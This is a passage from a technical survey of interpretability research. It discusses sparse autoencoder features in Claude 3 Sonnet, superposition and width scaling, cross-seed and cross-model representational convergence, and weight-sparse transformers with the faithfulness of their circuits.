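Bricken and colleagues had found legible latents in a one-layer transformer. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream in the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they stayed inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million were in use.

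Some latents tracked more than tokens. One was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on other errors, such as division by zero. When the team fixed it at three times its highest observed value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they fixed it at a large negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Another latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers, even if a function did so only by calling another one. When the team forced this latent on, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

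Such extreme values show that a direction can change the output, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary text. The team tested this reliance by setting latents to zero. For the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", two latents contributed most to the model favouring "sad" over "happy". One responded to people wanting to be alone and the other to expressions of sadness.

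The team had chosen these latents because they were interesting. In a random sample, explanations predicted the activity of latents better than that of neurons. This is weaker evidence, however, because in the larger Pythia models, automatic scores differ little between trained and untrained networks.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept was more likely to have its own latent if it occurred often in text, and the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The missing latents reflect the limits of the dictionary more than those of the model, which can represent a rare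 concept by combining several common ones. Larger dictionaries also split single latents into several, so that one latent for San Francisco became two and then eleven.

Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. They also thought that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had. They had no independent way to tell whether a dictionary of features was right.

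The Claude 3 Sonnet study covered one model, now several generations old, whose size Anthropic didn't disclose. It therefore shows that legible latents exist in a large model, but not that they become more common with size. Researchers have since trained SAEs on many open models and easily found legible latents again. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sets of SAEs that cover every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of models in the Qwen3 family. It presents them as evidence that interpretable features appear across architectures, but notes that training SAEs for large models remains very expensive. Over the same period, the work on absorption, restricted dictionaries and simple probes made it less likely that the latents in an SAE's dictionary are the basic features the model uses.

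### Overlapping features and the value of width

Superposition theory makes a prediction about size that doesn't depend on anyone describing the features. If a unit vector has $m$ coordinates, their squares add up to 1, so each square is $1/m$ on average. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors therefore also averages $1/m$. If a model's errors come mainly from features leaking into one another, its loss should follow

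$$L(m) \approx L_0 + \frac{C}{m}$$

where $m$ is the width of the model, $L_0$ is the loss that no extra width can remove, and $C$ is a constant. Doubling the width would halve the second term.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that when many features overlapped in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the loss that widening the model can remove was inversely proportional to its width. They then fitted the losses of four families of open language models and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where exact inverse proportion would give 1. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width would leave 53% of the removable loss instead of 50%.

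Guo and colleagues found that the toy model's loss falls as one over width, as predicted, only above the critical width, where every feature has a direction. Below it, the loss depends only weakly on width. The exponent of width also depends on how often each feature occurs. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ is large enough, the exponent approaches $2(\alpha - 1)$, so for $\alpha = 2$ the loss would fall as one over the width squared.

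Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so Liu and colleagues used tokens instead, treating each token's vector in the output matrix as a feature direction. They measured the vectors' lengths and overlaps. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a loss of about $1/m$.

Tokens are a convenient but poor substitute for the features that interpretability researchers look for. The output vectors for 50,000 tokens can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, so they have to overlap whatever the model has learned, and random vectors would show the same $1/m$ pattern. The measurements also don't show whether features such as tense or truth overlap in the middle layers. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify why the whole network's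 loss falls with size. A stronger test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the measured overlap predicts the new loss.

Width is also hard to separate from depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, note that a transformer's number of weights grows roughly as its depth times the square of its width. They trained small language models in 152 shapes, with up to 50 million weights, and found that the best depth grew as the number of weights to the power 0.46. With ten times as many weights, the best model would be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide, so comparing losses across a family of models mixes the effects of width and depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits separate terms for width, depth and training time to the Pythia models, but its evidence is less conclusive for width and depth than for time,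 because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

A toy model that matches language models in one respect, such as a scaling exponent, can still differ from them in another. In the toy model from *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), superposition makes the loss fall roughly as one over training time. In the Pythia models, the loss falls much more slowly, as one over the cube root of training time.

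If the formula held for features in the middle layers, a wider model should be easier to read with linear probes, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. But a larger model might use its extra dimensions to represent more features, and measurements of the output matrix can't show whether it does.

### Predictions from different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested whether size makes separate training runs more alike. They used five seeds at each of the five sizes in PolyPythias and compared the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that two runs give to the next token:

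$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

This divergence is zero if the two runs make identical predictions. If one gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, it is 0.37. Averaged over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models are learning |
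|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Very little; every token is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | To use long contexts, as induction heads form |

The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, so the runs were improving in different ways as they diverged during the third phase. That phase includes step 1,000, which is about when Ge and colleagues saw most lasting latents begin to form in other Pythia models.

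In the last phase, runs of larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Size helped more with some words than others. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than before it. Even with 410 million weights, the largest size tested, runs disagreed on nouns at least as much as at the start. This fits the expectation from superposition theory that common features recur more reliably than rare ones, although it doesn't test features directly.

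Fehlauer and colleagues measured only outputs, and two runs can make similar predictions with different internal parts. The theorem that equal predictions fix the representation up to a linear map doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the last activation and requires the predictions to be exactly equal. Attention heads were harder to match across seeds in the deeper models that Bali and colleagues trained. The Pythia models also differ in more than size, since only the three smallest sizes share a learning rate.

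### Do different models come to agree?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim about size, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if the networks receive different kinds of input. If this is right, much of a language model's internal structure depends on what the text describes, and other models should share that structure.

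"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models using 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. The language model processed the captions and the vision model processed the pictures. For each picture and its caption, the comparison used the ten captions with the closest activations in the language model and the ten pictures with the closest activations in the vision model. The score is the average share of those ten captions that belong to one of the ten pictures. More capable language models tended to have higher scores.

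Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size can raise similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common. Width affects measures that compare whole sets of activations, such as centred kernel alignment. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated random activations with $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions, measured on $n$ inputs, the squared covariances between their coordinates add up on average to

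$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

instead of zero. After rescaling, chance similarity grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, which reached 8 in these experiments. Neighbour scores have a chance level of only $10/1023$, or about 1%, whatever the width. Depth affects both kinds of measure, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 32 layers give 1,024.

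To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, so that a photograph of a bridge might go with the caption for a dog, and compute the score again. Each shuffle applies to all the layers at once, and they again keep only the best match, so the chance scores benefit from the same search as the real one. Here is an invented example with 19 shuffles. The real score and the 19 shuffled ones make 20 in total, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is the 19th when they are sorted from lowest to highest. The real score can exceed that only by beating all the shuffled ones. With threshold $\tau$, the calibrated score is

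$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

| Invented example | Two small models | Two large models |
|---|---|---|
| Real score $s$ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Highest shuffled score $\tau$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated score | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The raw score suggests that the large models agree more. Measured against chance, they agree slightly less.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86, with similarity measured by linear centred kernel alignment. After calibration it was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in similarity with size. When they measured similarity by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were more similar to vision models in which items they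 placed close together, but not in the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore tested a global measure that ignores exact distances, the number of links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

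You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. Under a moderately strict rule, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's credit to about 39%, the local and global scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. Stricter rules also flattened the rise in scores with capability. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, at both scales, but much less on the distances between them.

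The second half of that conclusion agrees with Gröger and colleagues. The first half is less secure, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the global measure is partly local, and its close correlation with the neighbour score is unsurprising.

### Limits of the convergence evidence

Shuffling only tests whether two models' activations are related at all. This is informative for a language model and a vision model, which share no input. But two language models reading the same sentence would pass even without training, because they receive the same tokens. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, reports an average centred kernel alignment of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. A high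 similarity between two language models therefore has to be compared with an untrained baseline before it counts as convergence through learning.

The trend in agreement between language and vision models also depends on the data. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend levels off for newer language models and that earlier tests had used small, sparse datasets. Agreement dropped on larger datasets, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that this is at least partly because the number of neighbours was kept fixed. The ten nearest items are the closest 1% of a set of 1,000 but the closest 0.001% of a set of a million, so agreeing on them requires much finer distinctions.

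*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models from older and newer families. The correlation between shared neighbours and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions of photographs. It was still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Shared neighbours did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematical word problems, which suggests that the trend concerns knowledge of the world more than general capability.

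Agreement between language and vision models remains modest. With Wikipedia captions, the best score Herbst and colleagues show is 0.143, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Detailed descriptions raised the best scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that process the same kind of input.

Language models also differ in how they represent fine distinctions. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how 16 models rank the distances between sentences. The correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 among the closest neighbours. This need not contradict the finding that local agreement survives calibration, because the two studies measured different things. Gröger and colleagues measured whether agreement on which items are neighbours rises with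 capability, while Wu and Khosla measured agreement on distances, which Gröger and colleagues had also found to be weak locally. Part of the drop may be statistical, because close neighbours lie at similar distances, so small differences can change their order.

### What else changes with size

Besides having more weights, a larger model is usually wider and deeper than a smaller one, it may have a different learning rate or more training text, and researchers often give it an SAE with more latents. Studies of convergence compare models by capability, which also depends on the model family and the year of release. The better-supported effects of size are lower loss, linear maps that work for rarer facts, and, in models of up to 410 million weights, more similar predictions from models trained with different seeds. The growing agreement between models on which inputs are neighbours is more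 closely tied to capability than to size.

These findings don't show that individual units become easier to interpret in larger models, or that two training runs of a large model would produce the same units. Testing both would require training a large model several times, changing only the random seed, and using the same interpretability tools, with untrained models as controls, at every model size.

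## Comparison with transformers trained to be legible

Some researchers have changed a transformer's architecture or training to make its parts easier to understand. Researchers can compare these models with ordinary transformers to estimate how much legibility ordinary training fails to produce, and what trade-offs adding it would involve.

### An early attempt at readable neurons

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers with

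$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

which makes large values suppress small ones. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), survives almost intact, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This gives the network a reason to put each feature on its own neuron.

On its own, the change made models predict only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a step that rescaled the neurons' values afterwards fixed this. Judges then spent a minute or two looking at the examples that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. With 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

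The rescaling could amplify patterns that SoLU had shrunk, which probably let the model still spread some features over many neurons, at activation levels too low for the judges to notice. In an informal check that was not blind, one neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", but its weak activations occurred on unrelated text much more often after rescaling than before. Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. They later lost confidence in their measure because the examples that activate a neuron most strongly are little guide to what it does the rest of the time.

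### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

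A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept from hundreds of coordinates, so the model has to store each concept in fewer coordinates. Restricting the connections also gives the residual stream a preferred set of coordinates, which an ordinary transformer lacks, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To measure legibility, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit is a set of nodes and the nonzero weights, or edges, that connect them. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The team trained an on/off switch for every node, penalising errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. They fixed each switched-off node at its average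 value over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

At equal loss on the training text, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model. Ablation tests showed that each circuit was both sufficient and necessary for its task. The model could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation, but performed far worse when only the circuit's few nodes were removed.

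### A circuit with nine connections

One task is to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

A later attention head combines the two neurons' outputs. The first neuron supplies the key, which the head compares with a query from the current token to determine where to attend. The second supplies the value, which the head copies. Because the query is roughly constant, the head attends to the opening mark wherever it is and copies its type. In a made-up example where the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and 90% of the attention is on the opening mark, the head would write +0.9 or −0.9, and the sign would determine which closing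 mark becomes more probable.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. This method is flawed because one open bracket in ten tokens gives the same average as two in twenty. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and the complete model, with all its nodes active, did fail. This successful prediction is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the pruning had not optimised the behaviour they predicted.

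The team examined circuits that it chose because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Even these varied in how cleanly they separated from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the task uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the team thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

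### What legibility costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for solid blocks of a matrix, but only about 60 trillion outside them. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so they don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never match the most capable models.

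Legibility also trades off directly against prediction. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The team could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and Barez and colleagues still describe that limit as a challenge. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

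### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only two of them did on the third.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a task the model could not have learned, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One was active on men's names in the full model and on women's names in the pruned one.

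In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and giving the opposite answer. Of 100 pruning runs on the same model, 77 reached the target, and many of those produced circuits that used this shortcut. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the complete model gave the right word an average probability of 81%.

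These failures concern the pruning, and Drori does not take them as evidence against sparse training. Drori also set the unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on a search that can assemble a circuit the model doesn't use, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a search that avoids this problem.

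### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules, as Python functions, for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the current token is *import* or *from*".

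To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ holds, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The inverse is calculated like the recovery, but with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule holds at no more than half of all positions and has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If 1 unit of that increase remains when the weight is restored only where the rule holds, and 8 units remain when it is restored only where the rule does not hold, the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, which meets both thresholds. A rule that held at a random half of positions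 would get about 0.5 on both.

The strictest version repeats the test on ten new samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score passes reliably. All the percentages refer to nonzero weights:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
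| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense, mixed text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model has about 2% as many weights as the dense one. The dense model has more interpretable weights in total, but they are harder to find because only 1.5% of its weights pass the test for interpretability, compared with about 10% of the sparse model's.

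Part of the gap may come from measurement, because few weights in the dense models have much effect individually, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. The absolute rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, though the four models ranked in the same order with every rule-writing model tried.

Passing the test also shows only a modest amount, because a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. Most of the rules depend on a single token, such as whether it is a digit, but others need context. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. Rules in this form can't express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the method would miss a weight that depends on them.

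### Tangled, or in other coordinates

The gap between sparse and dense models may exist because ordinary training produces computations that really are tangled, or because it produces orderly ones in coordinates that these tools don't use.

The second explanation plausibly accounts for part of the gap because of how Gao and colleagues count nodes. They treat each coordinate of the residual stream as a possible node, but a feature's direction in a dense model usually spans nearly all the coordinates, so one feature can add hundreds of nodes to a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates that the MLP writes to. With a better method of ranking the neurons, about 200 of them accounted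 for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, which made the circuits as small as those built from SAE latents. The test sentences followed four simple templates, so harder behaviour may need many more neurons.

One can also look for better coordinates in the weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated each weight matrix of a trained GPT-2 as a product of two sparse ones:

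$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Replacing all 48 matrices this way raised the loss to 3.90, and adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text. On two tasks, the converted model's circuits were about as small as those of the model trained from scratch. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance or even improved it, while the converted model's circuits passed the same test.

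This suggests that a dense model is closer to a sparse one than its raw weights make it appear. But both models kept about a third of their weights, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept only one in 1,000. The adjustment also changed the model it was meant to explain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) similarly splits the weights of a small ordinary language model into simple components, and the model needs only a few of them for any given input.

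Attention provides the best evidence for real tangling. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on every link between two tokens, while holding the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links as its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo kept 0.44% as its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a sequence of letters took 61 attention heads before this extra training and 9 after it.

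Attention links connect tokens, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change them, so a change of coordinates can't explain this result. The original models used far more links than they needed, and Draye and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training discourages this. At least for attention, then, a model can be made a good deal more legible with almost no loss in predictive performance, but ordinary training doesn't produce that legibility.

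### Bridges from sparse to dense models

If dense models contain orderly computations in other coordinates, a sparse model might translate them into a more legible form. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The conversion from sparse to dense activations is linear. They also trained hybrids, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions.

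The team then edited one coordinate in the sparse model and made the corresponding change in the dense model. In the first test, a string opened with a double quotation mark, and they set the coordinate for quote type to its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a coordinate that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

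These edits show that a legible unit in the sparse model can correspond to a usable direction in the dense one, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps. Training also optimized the bridges to produce activations that the dense model could use. The evidence so far covers two tasks and four-layer models. An untrained dense model would be a useful control.

The bracket circuit allows a comparison between sparse and dense models without a trained bridge. Gao and colleagues found the circuit's flaw, that it averages over the whole context, only because the sparse model was readable. When they gave the same long nested lists to dense models of similar ability, those models also made the mistake.
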